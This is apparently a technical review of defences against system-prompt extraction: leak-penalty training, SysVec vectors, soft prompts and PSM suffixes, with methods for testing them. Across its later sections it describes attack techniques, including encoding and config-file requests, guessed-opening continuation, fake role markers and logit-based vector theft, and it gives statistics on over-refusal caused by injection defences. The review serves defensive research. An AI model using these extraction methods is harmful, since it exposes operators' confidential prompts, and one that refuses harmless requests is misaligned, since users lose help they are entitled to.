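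Suppose the average task gradient has a length of 0.05, because the gradients from different examples point in different directions and mostly cancel. The average penalty gradient over the extraction attempts has a length of 4, because the gradients from these attempts all push the model to copy less. Multiplying the penalty gradient by 0.5 and by 2% reduces its length to 0.04, so it influences the step almost as much as the task gradient does.

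Research on unlearning supports this. Choi, Yang and Park (2026) write in *SAUL* that the gradients for forgetting and for retaining often differ greatly in scale. They train with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and they track those sizes separately for the two objectives so that neither distorts the other. A developer training against leaks should at least log the lengths of the leak-penalty and task-loss gradients and the angle between them.

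### Letting λ adjust itself

Instead of choosing λ, the developer can choose how much leakage to accept. The problem is then to find the best task loss (plus any KL term) subject to 𝓛_leak ≤ ε. For this purpose it is better to average the leak term over extraction attempts alone, since otherwise halving their share would appear to halve the leakage. After each training step, λ changes according to the rule

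$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda + \eta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{leak}} - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where η is a small step size. While the model leaks too much, λ grows and the penalty counts for more. Once leakage is below the limit, λ shrinks and training concentrates on the task.

With ε at 0.1, η at 0.001 and a starting penalty of 2.3, λ rises by 0.0022 per step at first. It can't fall by more than 0.0001 per step, because the unlikelihood penalty can't go below zero. λ will therefore likely overshoot and then come down slowly.

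Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case for this approach. They trained a small classifier, requiring its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit that target, while a self-adjusting weight hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid. At the target, the classifier with the self-adjusting weight was 84% accurate, against 74% with the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each trial means another training run. The self-adjusting runs took about 2% to 5% longer in their two timing tests, though both used models far smaller than a language model.

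Sometimes no fixed weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give a one-variable problem in which any weight below 1 leads to a solution that ignores the limit, while any weight above 1 leads to one that satisfies it by much more than necessary and makes the main objective much worse. A language model could plausibly behave like this, leaking freely up to some λ and refusing nearly everything just above it. The simple update rule also failed to converge on their example until they damped the changes in λ.

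The best-known test on language models, *Safe RLHF* (2023), concerns harmful answers. It used reinforcement learning with a self-adjusting λ and compared this with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the self-adjusting version, with GPT-4 as the judge. Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, but the researchers also added new attacks between rounds, so the self-adjusting λ explains only part of the drop.

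Choi and colleagues come closest to the method a leak limit would need. They require the loss on the text to be forgotten to rise to a chosen level. Once it stays there, λ can fall to zero, which turns off the forgetting. This gives gradient ascent a stopping rule, which it otherwise lacks. Adding the same control to existing unlearning methods consistently left the models more useful on TOFU, the test with invented authors. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the control protects against prompt-based attacks.

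A model can meet a limit on average leakage and still leak its system prompt to one type of attack. If 22 types of attack have a penalty of zero and a 23rd has a penalty of 2.3, the average is only 0.1, but an attacker needs only the 23rd. One remedy is to give each type of attack its own limit and its own λ. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) goes further in an unlearning experiment, giving each of 400 examples its own set of four weights. It trains a small network to predict these weights from the model's internal representation of the example, so that the network can also set weights for new examples. Even then, a limit that holds on the training data may fail on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge.

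The developer can also reverse the problem and minimise leakage while limiting how much usefulness is lost. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) allow the loss on retained data to exceed the reference model's by a chosen percentage. If the reference model's loss is 1.2 and the allowance is 5%, the limit is 1.26. They argue that the model is already useful, so pushing its task loss lower only conflicts with forgetting. *PSM* also treats usefulness as the hard requirement when it searches for protective text to add to a prompt.

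For a model that many operators share, limiting the loss of usefulness seems better than limiting leakage. Every customer would notice worse answers, whereas OWASP already advises operators not to rely on the prompt staying secret. A limit on leakage suits a company that trains a model for a single product and knows how much harm a leak would do.

### Does the penalty have to damage copying?

The main objection to this training is that a model needs to be able to copy text, for example to pick out key sentences or, as an agent, to summarise what it has found. *You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025), which introduced the learned-vector defence SysVec, argues that developers can therefore only train a model to refuse attacks it recognises, so new kinds of attack will keep working.

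As evidence, the paper presents an attack that supplies a likely opening for the system prompt and avoids the wording of familiar extraction attempts. On Llama 3, a GPT-4o judge rated the extracted text 7.21 out of 10 for similarity to the true prompt, compared with 4.16 for a plain request. On the older Llama 2, both methods scored 5.12. One would expect this pattern if newer models had learned to refuse the familiar requests and little else. But the paper has no information on how those models were trained, and the rival defences in its main tests add text or formatting around the prompt or the user's message rather than training the model against leaks.

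A leak penalty can apply only to copying from the system prompt. During training, the same passage could appear in the system prompt in one example and in the user's message in another, with copying penalised only in the first. The model would then have to learn to tell where the text came from. Role markers provide the information needed to do this.

Two complications weaken the reply. Some of the system prompt is there for the model to repeat, such as the name of a tool or the terms of a returns policy, so this too depends on the operator marking what is confidential. A user may also paste in a guess at the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) shows that an attacker can infer from a refusal in this situation that the guess was right. The penalty should therefore not apply to words that the user has supplied, though it can still apply to anything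 the model adds after them.

The comparison suggested earlier, between refusal training alone and the same training with a penalty, could settle the disagreement if the penalty applied only to the system prompt. Researchers would start the model's answer with ten words from a passage and measure the probability it gives the passage's next word, once with the passage in the system prompt and once with it in the user's message. The reply would be right if the penalty lowered that probability only for the system prompt, including on held-out attacks. The objection would still hold if the penalty lowered the probability in both cases or worked only on attacks used in training.

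The objection is probably right about training on refusals to a narrow set of attacks, but the evidence does not establish its claim that training can do no more than this.

### Checking for side effects

To find damage to ordinary use, a developer should run at least the following checks on both the original and the trained model:

| What to check | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as asking what the assistant can do |
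| Quotation | Exact repetition of text the user has pasted, including text that looks like a system prompt |
| Obedience | System prompt rules that a program can check, such as answering in French |
| General ability | Standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and code |
| Long conversations | The same tests after many turns, and messages that contain several requests |

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the share of safe prompts that a model refuses fully or partly, and counts the two kinds separately. It finds that the rate depends on the combination of defence and model, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. Obedience needs a separate test because a model that has learned to avoid the words of its prompt might also stop following them; Nell, for example, might no longer recommend Harbour pans. In long conversations, the trained model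 must be compared with the original, because *You Can’t Steal Nothing* found that an ordinary Llama 2 followed its written prompt less well as the conversation grew.

The most worrying recent measurements come from defences against prompt injection rather than extraction. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two fine-tuning methods, StruQ and SecAlign. They put two unrelated, harmless questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in one message and scored each answer.

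| Model | Refused first question | Refused second question | Accuracy on first | Accuracy on second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

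A test with one question per message would have missed most of this damage. Both methods train a model to ignore instructions hidden in outside data. That data usually comes late in the input, which probably explains why the model does worse on the second question. Training against extraction could also teach a model to ignore later text if the attack always came after a genuine question.

Words common in attacks had a smaller effect. On 113 harmless prompts containing such words, Llama 3 refused 7.1% before training, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 15.0% with StruQ but fell to zero with SecAlign. The increase of up to 50 percentage points reported in the paper's abstract is for separate guard models that screen messages.

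OpenAI's training on conflicting instructions, which included secrets in the system message, did far less harm. Guo and colleagues mixed in some tasks meant to preserve general ability. GPT-5-Mini scored 0.83 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, both before and after training, and its score on competition mathematics rose from 0.93 to 0.94. However, its win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. People may therefore like the trained model's answers less even though it does just as well on science and mathematics, and a developer who tested only those subjects would not find out.

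### How many harmless users does a refusal rate affect?

Extraction attempts are rare in most products, so even a low rate of false refusals can affect many more customers than attackers. Suppose that one query in 1,000 is an attack and the model wrongly refuses 1% of the others. It then refuses about ten harmless queries for every attack it receives. Even if it refuses 95% of attacks, only about 9% of its refusals are of attacks.

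The false refusal rate would have to be 0.1% to bring false refusals down to one per attack. Showing that a model meets this rate takes a large test. If it refuses none of 3,000 harmless requests, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, but 100 requests without a refusal show only that it is below about 3%.

The requests must also resemble real traffic. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* generally found more over-refusal on XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that look unsafe, than on ordinary requests to an assistant. If a model refuses 5% of such prompts, and they make up 2% of real queries, these refusals affect 0.1% of all queries. A high refusal rate on a difficult test set is therefore a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure how many customers will be affected.

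A false refusal is also easier to recover from than a leak, because a customer can usually rephrase the question, but an operator can't take back a prompt that someone has published. Ten false refusals for each attack stopped might be tolerable if stopping an attack always prevented a leak. But many attacks would have failed anyway, and a persistent attacker will try again.

### Choosing a model from the curve

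Whichever form of the objective they use, developers should train several models, changing λ or the limit each time, and plot leakage against usefulness. These results are invented:

| λ | Leak rate on held-out attacks | Task score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 79.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 79.1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 3% | 77.5 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 71.0 | 6.0% |

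The last model is a poor choice because it loses 6.5 points and its reduction in leakage could be due to chance. That leaves a choice between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2. The higher value halves the leak rate but makes false refusals five times as common. That might be worth it if an attacker makes only one attempt. But over 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one leak falls only from 99.8% to 95.2%, so 0.5 looks better unless the service also limits repeated attempts.

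Two reference points help in reading such a curve. Jiang and colleagues compare their defence with an unprotected model and with one that never receives the system prompt. The second can neither leak the prompt nor follow it, so its task score shows how much of the usefulness depends on the prompt.

The curve should also include defences that don't require retraining the model. Jiang and colleagues check each output for signs of the prompt, and an operator can trace a whole curve by adjusting how readily the check flags an answer. Combining defences may also help. Guo and colleagues found that adding a second model as an output monitor cut the success rate of human attackers on their trained model from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks. On fixed tests, however, the extra safeguards they tried made that model little more robust and reduced its capability more than they had reduced the original model's.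 Some made both robustness and capability worse. Training with a leak penalty is worthwhile only if it gives a better trade-off than adding a monitor to the original model.

Choosing the best of several models makes its leak rate look slightly better than it is, because the choice depends partly on luck. The developer should measure the chosen model again on attacks that were not used to train or choose it.

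## Training a substitute for the written prompt

A leak penalty leaves the system prompt in the context and makes the model less likely to recite it. A developer can instead remove the written prompt from the context and train a substitute meant to make the model answer as if it had read the prompt. The substitute might be a vector added inside the model, a sequence of artificial tokens or a small change to the model's parameters.

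With no prompt text in the context, the model has nothing to copy, so a verbatim leak becomes very unlikely whatever the attacker asks. A semantic leak remains possible, because users can learn the rules by watching the model follow them. Each system prompt also needs its own substitute, whereas a company can train a leak penalty into a model once for all its operators.

Written prompts can leak even when nobody asks for them. In one experiment in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), researchers placed a protective system prompt after a long series of jailbreak examples, and Gemma-3-27B tended to repeat the prompt before answering. The paper suggests that operators who need secrecy consider steering the model through its internal state instead, but leaves the question to later work.

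### SysVec: putting the prompt into one vector

As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, the hidden state. SysVec, the method introduced in *You Can’t Steal Nothing*, adds a trained vector *v* to the hidden state *h* at one layer ℓ:

$$h_\ell \;\rightarrow\; h_\ell + c\,v$$

The constant *c* sets how strongly the vector steers the model. The rest of the model does not change, and the service no longer includes the written prompt.

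The researchers used prompts that had leaked online from five ChatGPT applications: a Dungeons & Dragons game master, a video-game character called Paimon, a machine-learning tutor, an academic writing adviser and a teacher of Stoic philosophy. For each application, GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions that a user might ask. The researchers trained on 800 of these and kept the other 200 for testing.

The model answered each training question twice, once with the written prompt and once without it. For Nell, the answer to a question about frying pans might recommend a Harbour pan with the prompt and list several brands without it. Training raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second, using a loss modelled on DPO. The log-ratios compare each answer's probability under the original model with and without the vector, and the written prompt is absent in both cases. Only *v* changes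 during training, so the vector has to account for the whole difference between the two answers.

On Llama-3-8B, the vector preserved almost all of the prompt's usefulness. GPT-4o rated usefulness from 1 to 10. It rated leakage on the same scale, by how similar the extracted text was to the true prompt, and the table gives the average over ten attacks. The table also covers two other substitutes for the written prompt. LoRA fine-tuning adds a small set of trained parameters to the model, and a soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors that the model reads in place of tokens.

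| Version | Usefulness | Leak rating |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 7.35 | 5.68 |
| SysVec | 7.32 | 2.94 |
| LoRA, same training time as SysVec | 4.47 | 2.90 |
| LoRA, trained to convergence | 5.84 | 2.98 |
| Soft prompt, same training time as SysVec | 6.05 | 3.21 |
| Soft prompt, trained to convergence | 6.41 | 3.73 |
| No prompt | 3.49 | not given |

SysVec clearly did best here, but part of its advantage may come from its loss rather than from the vector. The LoRA and soft-prompt versions used ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, while SysVec used a preference loss to learn from the rejected ones too. Training a LoRA adapter with the same preference loss would show whether the loss contributed.

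The vector also did little harm to general ability. Compared with the written prompt, accuracy on MMLU fell by about 5% with LoRA and by less than 1% with SysVec. The vector kept working in long conversations, where the written prompt lost its effect on Llama 2.

Training took about 27 minutes per prompt on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The vector saves computing time because the model no longer processes the prompt's text. By the paper's estimate, this saving makes up for the computing time used in training after roughly 700 to 3,200 queries with answers of normal length.

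### How much does SysVec still reveal?

The leak rating of 2.94 is hard to interpret because the table has no rating for a guess made without any prompt. The vector still reveals a good deal if the judge rates such guesses about 1, but almost nothing beyond what anyone could guess if it rates them about 3.

The LoRA results point towards the second reading. With limited training, LoRA achieved only about a quarter of the written prompt's gain in usefulness, but its leak rating was already 2.90. Further training raised usefulness from 4.47 to 5.84 and the leak rating by only 0.08. The rating would probably have risen more if it mainly measured what the model had learned about the prompt.

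Another score in the paper suggests that little of the prompt's text leaks with SysVec. Under one combined attack on Llama 3, the embedding similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt was 0.78 with the written prompt and 0.19 with SysVec. But the researchers noticed that repeated attacks on SysVec produced answers that were worded differently but similar in meaning. The model could be describing its role consistently, which would be a semantic leak, or making the same generic guess each time. Running the attacks on a model with no prompt would help distinguish between these explanations and would take little extra work.

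The tests also used old models with at most 8 billion parameters. The prompts were between 261 and 996 tokens long, much shorter than some production prompts. In a test of 20 more prompts on Llama 3, the average leak rating was 2.4 with SysVec and 5.1 with the written prompt. This makes it less likely that the five original applications were unusual, but it doesn't show whether the results hold for larger models or much longer prompts.

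An attacker may not need the prompt's text to copy the product. *You Can't Steal Nothing* tests an attacker who knows the defence, runs the same model locally and can see the logits behind the target's answers. The attacker sends 5,000 questions and trains a second vector until the local model's probabilities match the target's. For the Paimon application on Llama 2, the copied vector scored 6.89 for usefulness, compared with 7.80 for the original vector and 7.76 for the written prompt.

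The researchers then tried to turn the copied vector back into words. Twenty reconstructed prompts had an average usefulness of only 3.35, partly because the method could not produce texts as long as the prompt. The researchers conclude that the defence makes theft considerably harder, but point out that an attacker can copy the behaviour of any model that follows its prompt well, however the operator protects the prompt.

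Both points are fair, but the copied vector matters more to an operator who mainly worries about competition. A rival could use it to offer a similar product without reading the prompt. The attack needs more access than most attackers have, and the copied vector works only on the same model. Returning text without logits would make the attack harder, though the attacker could still train on the answers.

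### Soft prompts that imitate the original

A model normally replaces each token of a written prompt with a vector, called an embedding, that it looks up in a table. The vectors in a soft prompt don't have to match any entry in that table, so they may not correspond to any text. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to hide system prompts.

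They started from ten random tokens and adjusted them until the model answered as it did with the original prompt. Write *M*(*s*, *u*) for the model's output with the written prompt *s* and user message *u*, and *ŝ* for the substitute. The objective is

$$\min_{\hat{s}}\;\sum_{u}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(M(s,u),\,M(\hat{s},u)\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\big(M(s,u),\,M(\hat{s},u)\big)\Big]$$

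The cross-entropy term makes the original answer's tokens likely under the substitute. The KL term also matches the probabilities of the alternative tokens, which provides more information for training than the answer alone. Unlike SysVec's objective, this one uses no rejected answers.

The training objective does not reward secrecy. Pape and colleagues relied on the random starting point to produce a substitute that worked but revealed nothing, and this failed when the substitute had to consist of ordinary tokens. For an instruction to reply in a pirate accent, the search produced a mostly garbled string that contained the words "Speak pirate tone". Adding a term to the objective that favoured unreadable strings made the substitute less readable, but the model's answers then matched the original answers less closely.

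The soft prompt avoided this conflict. Pape and colleagues trained it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 640 inputs for training and 160 for testing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they measured how similar the answers were to those given with the written prompt. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 with the soft prompt and 0.73 with no prompt. Two sets of answers sampled with the written prompt had a similarity of 0.80, so answers given with the soft prompt were about as close to the originals as a second sample from the written prompt. The soft prompt's slightly higher score may come from reporting each score at its best point during optimisation.

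For a real prompt that leaked from a custom version of ChatGPT, the similarity was 0.80 with the soft prompt, 0.74 with no prompt and 0.77 between two samples from the original prompt. In both cases the scores with and without a prompt differ little, so they are a rather crude measure of whether the soft prompt preserved every instruction.

Pape and colleagues tried to recover the prompts in three ways:

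- **Extraction attacks.** They sent the 105 messages from Zhang and colleagues. With the written prompts, between 11.5 and 27.25 of these messages on average recovered at least 90% of the text, depending on the style the prompt asked for. With the soft prompts, none did.
- **Nearest tokens.** They assumed that the attacker had stolen the soft prompt and the model's weights, and replaced each vector with the closest real token. The result was mostly the random tokens from which training had started.
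- **Searching for readable text.** With the same access, they looked for fluent text that had the same effect as the soft prompt. This recovered fragments such as "pirate accents" but no complete instruction.

The first test provides little evidence about semantic leaks. If a prompt instructs the model to talk like a pirate, every answer reveals that instruction, but a word-matching score won't detect the leak. The results show that the soft prompt protects the operator's wording, which has little value for a prompt this simple.

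The third attack deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The paper calls the scenario very unrealistic because the attacker needs the stolen vectors, but the nearest-token test suggests that the vectors contribute little as a starting point. The rest of the search depends on how the model answers, so an attacker who could query the service, see its probabilities and run the same open model might be able to carry out a similar attack. Neither study tested this.

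Pape and colleagues also found that LoRA adapters imitated the written prompt about as well as soft prompts did, whereas *You Can't Steal Nothing* found LoRA much less useful than SysVec. The results probably differ largely because Pape and colleagues mostly used prompts of around ten tokens that set a task and a style, while the SysVec prompts contained hundreds of tokens of detailed rules. In the SysVec comparison, LoRA could also change only two kinds of weights in the attention layers. LoRA therefore seems able to encode a simple instruction, but there is only weak evidence that it can encode detailed ones.

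Pape and colleagues' adapters took up 328 times as much storage as their soft prompts, which had only ten vectors each. An adapter would be only about three times as large as a soft prompt with 1,000 vectors.

*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the written prompt with trained embeddings. This proxy is meant to keep the model useful on ordinary queries but be meaningless to anyone who extracts it. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of extraction attacks by software agents, describes the training as 50 passes over representative queries, with access to the model's weights and gradients. The operator must also be able to feed embeddings directly into the model.

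### Rules that the training questions miss

A substitute can learn only the parts of the prompt that change the answers in its training set. Suppose one of Nell's rules matters for one question in 5,000. If 800 training questions come from the same traffic, there is an 85% chance that none of them involves the rule. The vector would then get no training on that rule, and an ordinary test of usefulness probably wouldn't detect the omission.

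The SysVec results show a mild sign of this problem. When a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote the test questions, SysVec scored 0.23, 0.08 and 0.37 points lower on usefulness than the written prompt on the three models tested. These differences are small, but language models given the same instructions wrote both sets of questions, and real customers are likely to ask stranger things. A developer should therefore write training questions for each rule in the prompt, especially for rare rules with serious consequences, such as what to do when a customer reports an injury.

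The same limit can help protect secrets. If no training answer uses Nell's reference code, the vector is unlikely to contain it, and an attack can't extract a code that isn't there. But if Nell needs the code to do her job, the substitute has to reproduce it exactly, and neither study tested whether a substitute can reproduce codes, tool names or web addresses exactly.

Operators can work around this problem by keeping the exact strings in a short written prompt and using the vector for the confidential rules. The SysVec paper tested a simple version of this by combining the vector with a written instruction to answer in French. The model complied in 91.0% of cases, compared with 92.5% when the whole prompt was written. The written prompt can still leak, so this works best for text the operator doesn't mind users seeing.

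A substitute is also harder to inspect. An engineer can find the sentence in a written prompt that causes a fault, but can learn very little from reading a list of numbers. Pape and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could use their method to hide instructions meant to defraud or manipulate users, and they ask developers to tell auditors about its use where appropriate. At a minimum, the operator should keep the original text and a record of which version each substitute came from.

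### PSM: keeping the text and adding to it

SysVec and soft prompts need access that customers of a hosted model usually lack. *PSM* is for developers who can only send text and read the answers. It leaves the system prompt unchanged and searches for a protective suffix, called a shield. The search changes no parameters, but it has the same two aims as training with a leak penalty.

The leak score combines the results of 50 extraction attacks. Write *r*_a for the ROUGE-L recall after attack *a*. The score is a smooth version of the maximum:

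$$L = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a} e^{\beta r_a}, \qquad \beta = 10$$

Unlike a plain average, this score gives the worst attacks most of the weight. Usefulness, *U*, compares the model's answers to ordinary questions with reference answers written by GPT-4o. A value of 1 means that the answers are as close to the references with the suffix as without it. The search then minimises

$$L + 100\,\max(0,\;0.9 - U)$$

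The large multiplier makes a usefulness of at least 0.9 nearly a fixed requirement. If *U* falls just 0.01 below that, the penalty is 1, which equals the difference in *L* between no leakage and a full leak on every attack.

To run the search, GPT-4o-mini proposes five suffixes, the program scores them, and GPT-4o-mini receives up to ten of the best so far before proposing five more. The search stops after ten rounds, or earlier if *U* is at least 0.9 and *L* is below 0.65. The limit on *L* is loose, because it still holds if one attack recovers 64% of the prompt's words and the others recover nothing, or if all 50 attacks recover about 25%.

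The final suffixes still did well on attacks that the search had not used. The table gives average success rates for Raccoon, a published set of 59 attacks, on 30 application-style prompts. A judge counted an attack as successful if the output contained a full paraphrase of the prompt.

| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| Fixed instruction not to reveal the prompt | 28% | 51% | 11% |
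| Filter on five-word runs | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| PSM suffix | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Filter, with output requested in another language | 32% | 48% | 11% |
| PSM suffix, with output requested in another language | 9% | 6% | 3% |

The suffix still protected the prompt when the attacker asked for a translation, while the filter mostly failed. The suffix also did much better than the fixed instruction, which suggests that operators who protect a prompt with one stock sentence are missing an easy improvement.

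These rates are averages over attacks and don't count partial leaks, so they may understate what a persistent attacker could learn. The usefulness score stayed between 99.7% and 114.8% of the original, but it covers questions within each application's normal purpose and doesn't test for over-refusal. A suffix that made the model decline to explain what it can do might therefore pass. The paper leaves multi-message attacks to future work.

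*Just Ask* tested two written defences on hosted models. The better one, which described the known types of attack, reduced extraction by only 18.4%. The paper calls this the practical upper bound for prompt-based protection of models reached through an API. The *PSM* results make that claim hard to accept, because testing two handwritten instructions can't show how well a suffix found by search might work. But *Just Ask* used agents as attackers, whereas *PSM* used fixed lists of attacks, so a suffix found by *PSM* could do considerably worse against an attacker that adapts.

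### Which method is possible when

The choice depends mostly on who controls the model and how often the prompt changes.

| Method | Access needed | When the prompt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Leak penalty | Weights, once for all operators | No retraining |
| SysVec | Weights and control of one layer | Retrain the vector |
| Soft prompt | Weights and embeddings as input | Retrain the soft prompt |
| LoRA adapter | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Retrain the adapter |
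| PSM suffix | Ordinary access through an API | Test again and perhaps repeat the search |

An operator that runs an open model can use any of these methods, but on a hosted model it can usually use only the last, unless the provider offers more. *You Can't Steal Nothing* suggests that providers could accept a written prompt, train the vector and run it for the operator. This is technically plausible, and a provider could store one vector per application far more easily than one adapted model. The operator would still have to trust the provider with the text, as it does now.

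Written prompts are better suited to frequent changes. The SysVec researchers removed about 20% of the Stoic prompt, trained a vector on the rest and then updated the vector to match the full prompt. The update took about 15 minutes, 46% less than training from scratch. That is acceptable for a monthly revision but awkward for a team that edits its prompt several times a day, because each new vector also needs testing. With PSM, a full search for a new suffix sends about 2,500 attack messages as well as the ordinary questions, though the old suffix may still work after a small edit.

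Some context changes with every conversation, so a vector trained in advance could not replace it. For example, when the SysVec researchers extracted GPT-4o's system prompt, it included personal information that the service had stored about the user. A leak penalty trained on varied prompts could in principle protect such text, and so could a suffix, because both let the service change what the model reads.

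SysVec looks like the best substitute for an operator with its own model and a stable, valuable prompt, provided its results hold on current models. The operator should compare it with the written prompt on every important rule and include a version with no prompt in the leak tests. A searched suffix is the practical choice for most other operators, who could also add it to a model already trained with a leak penalty.

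## Testing the trained model with extraction attacks

A low training loss shows only that a model handles the attacks and system prompts in its training data. Attackers will use other attacks on other prompts, and they can try again after every failure. A test of the finished model therefore needs several parts:

| Part of the test | What the developer learns from it |
|---|---|
| System prompts that the training did not include | Whether the model protects any operator's text or only familiar texts |
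| The original model under the same attacks | How much of the protection comes from the training |
| Attacks from the training data | Whether the training took effect at all |
| Held-out attacks | Whether the protection extends to other types of attack |
| Adaptive attacks | What a determined attacker could extract |
| Harmless requests | How often the model declines requests it should answer |

### Setting up the comparison

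The system prompts used for testing should differ from those used for training in subject as well as wording. In *LeakAgent*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) took system prompts from a public collection, grouped them by meaning and assigned whole groups to either training or testing, which gave them 88 training prompts and 58 test prompts. They were training an attacker, but the same kind of split also suits training a defence.

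The prompts should also vary in length, because long ones seem to be harder to extract from any model. In their work on agents, Li and colleagues tested 150 system prompts on GPT-4o at five levels of complexity, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. A simple attack recovered gradually less as complexity increased, and it also did worse when the service showed only the final answer. A developer who tested a trained model on long prompts and compared the result with published figures for short ones would overestimate the effect of the training.

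Running the same attacks on the original model avoids this mistake and shows whether each attack works at all. Nie and colleagues ran PLeak, an automated attack explained below, on Llama 3.1 8B without any defence. The text it recovered had an average similarity of only 0.084 to the true prompt (1 means identical), so the attack was too weak to show whether a defence works.

This test should also include the comparison suggested earlier, between refusal training with and without a leak penalty. Two training runs with the same settings can produce somewhat different models, so it is better to train each version several times.

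The harmless requests can mirror the attacks, as they do in the training set. If a model refuses to encode the user's own text as well as the system prompt, it has probably learned to avoid encoding in general, and training has lowered its leak rate by removing an ordinary ability.

### Fixed requests

The simplest attacks are messages written in advance and sent unchanged. Examples are the 105 messages from Zhang and colleagues and the requests in Raccoon, the attack set used to test the PSM suffixes. Nayan and colleagues describe Raccoon as covering 14 categories of extraction strategy.

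Nie and colleagues tried 11 handwritten requests on six models and kept the best of ten answers for each system prompt. The average similarity to the true prompt ranged from 0.31 on GPT-4o-mini to 0.71 on Llama 3.1 70B. These models are no longer current, but the result shows how much of a system prompt an attacker could get without technical skill.

Fixed requests sometimes do better than sophisticated attacks. *Just Ask* compared several methods on a system prompt of 1,168 tokens, allowing three attempts each. On DeepSeek V3, Raccoon's fixed requests reached an embedding similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the paper's own adaptive agent. On GPT-4o, the fixed requests reached 0.70 and the agent reached 0.73. A developer should therefore run the fixed requests, which cost very little, even if stronger attacks are available.

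In the current version of their paper, Evertz and colleagues report tests in which the secret was again a four-digit key in the system prompt. They ran each of 14 attack types 100 times. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 leaked the key in 14.6% of attacks, and the 70-billion-parameter version leaked it in 22.4%. Neither version leaked it when asked harmless questions, so a test made up of ordinary conversations would have found nothing wrong.

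Leak rates differ widely between attack types, which the averages don't show. With fake role markers, the larger model leaked about 27 times as often as the smaller one. An attacker will settle on whatever works best, so the developer should report the highest leak rate for any attack type alongside the average.

Evertz and colleagues also moved the key from the system prompt into data that the model could read through a tool, such as a calendar or a file store. The leak rate rose to 20.3% for the smaller model and 63.0% for the larger one. These leaks came from tool data, not the system prompt, but they are a good reason to test a model with the tools it will have in the product.

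### Encoding and transformation requests

Some attacks ask for the system prompt in a different form, such as a file format or a code. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested such requests on seven models. They wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets such as keys and internal policies, then kept the 46 that did not leak under direct questions, so every leak in the test was one that direct questions alone would have missed.

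They also had a reasoning model rewrite the system prompts to make the confidentiality rules more explicit and give them priority over other instructions. The table gives leak rates for three of the models before and after this rewriting, which involved no training.

| Requested form | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file, first format | 91% → 41% | 63% → 7% | 87% → 61% |
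| Configuration file, second format | 96% → 63% | 61% → 4% | 89% → 54% |
| Letters replaced by similar-looking digits | 35% → 7% | 13% → 0% | 61% → 65% |
| Base64, an encoding for computer data | 9% → 0% | 4% → 2% | 9% → 4% |
| Morse code | 7% → 2% | 9% → 0% | 15% → 13% |

Sahu and colleagues think that the models treat these requests as harmless formatting tasks. This fits the results in the table, because the configuration formats leave the text readable and resemble work that developers often give a model. The more exotic codes mostly failed, although they would probably have worked better if the attacks depended on disguising the words.

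A judge model counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak, so the rates do not measure how often the model gave away a whole prompt. The paper's summary figures for groups of formats are also hard to compare across models. For four models, they are at least as high as the rate for any single format listed in the group, and usually higher, which suggests they count prompts leaked by at least one format. For the other three, they match the average rate across formats.

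A test of a trained model should first check that the model can convert harmless text into each format, as Sahu and colleagues did. A model that can't write Morse code won't leak its prompt in Morse code, whether or not it was trained to protect the prompt. The test should also use several wordings of the request for each format, because adding a single word consistently raised one attack's success rate.

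### Supplying a guessed opening

Many system prompts begin similarly, so an attacker can guess the first few words and try to get the model to continue. This attack, from *You Can't Steal Nothing*, raised the judge's leak rating on an undefended Llama 3 8B from 4.16 to 7.21. If the first guess yields a few more words of the prompt, the attacker can use them as the next opening.

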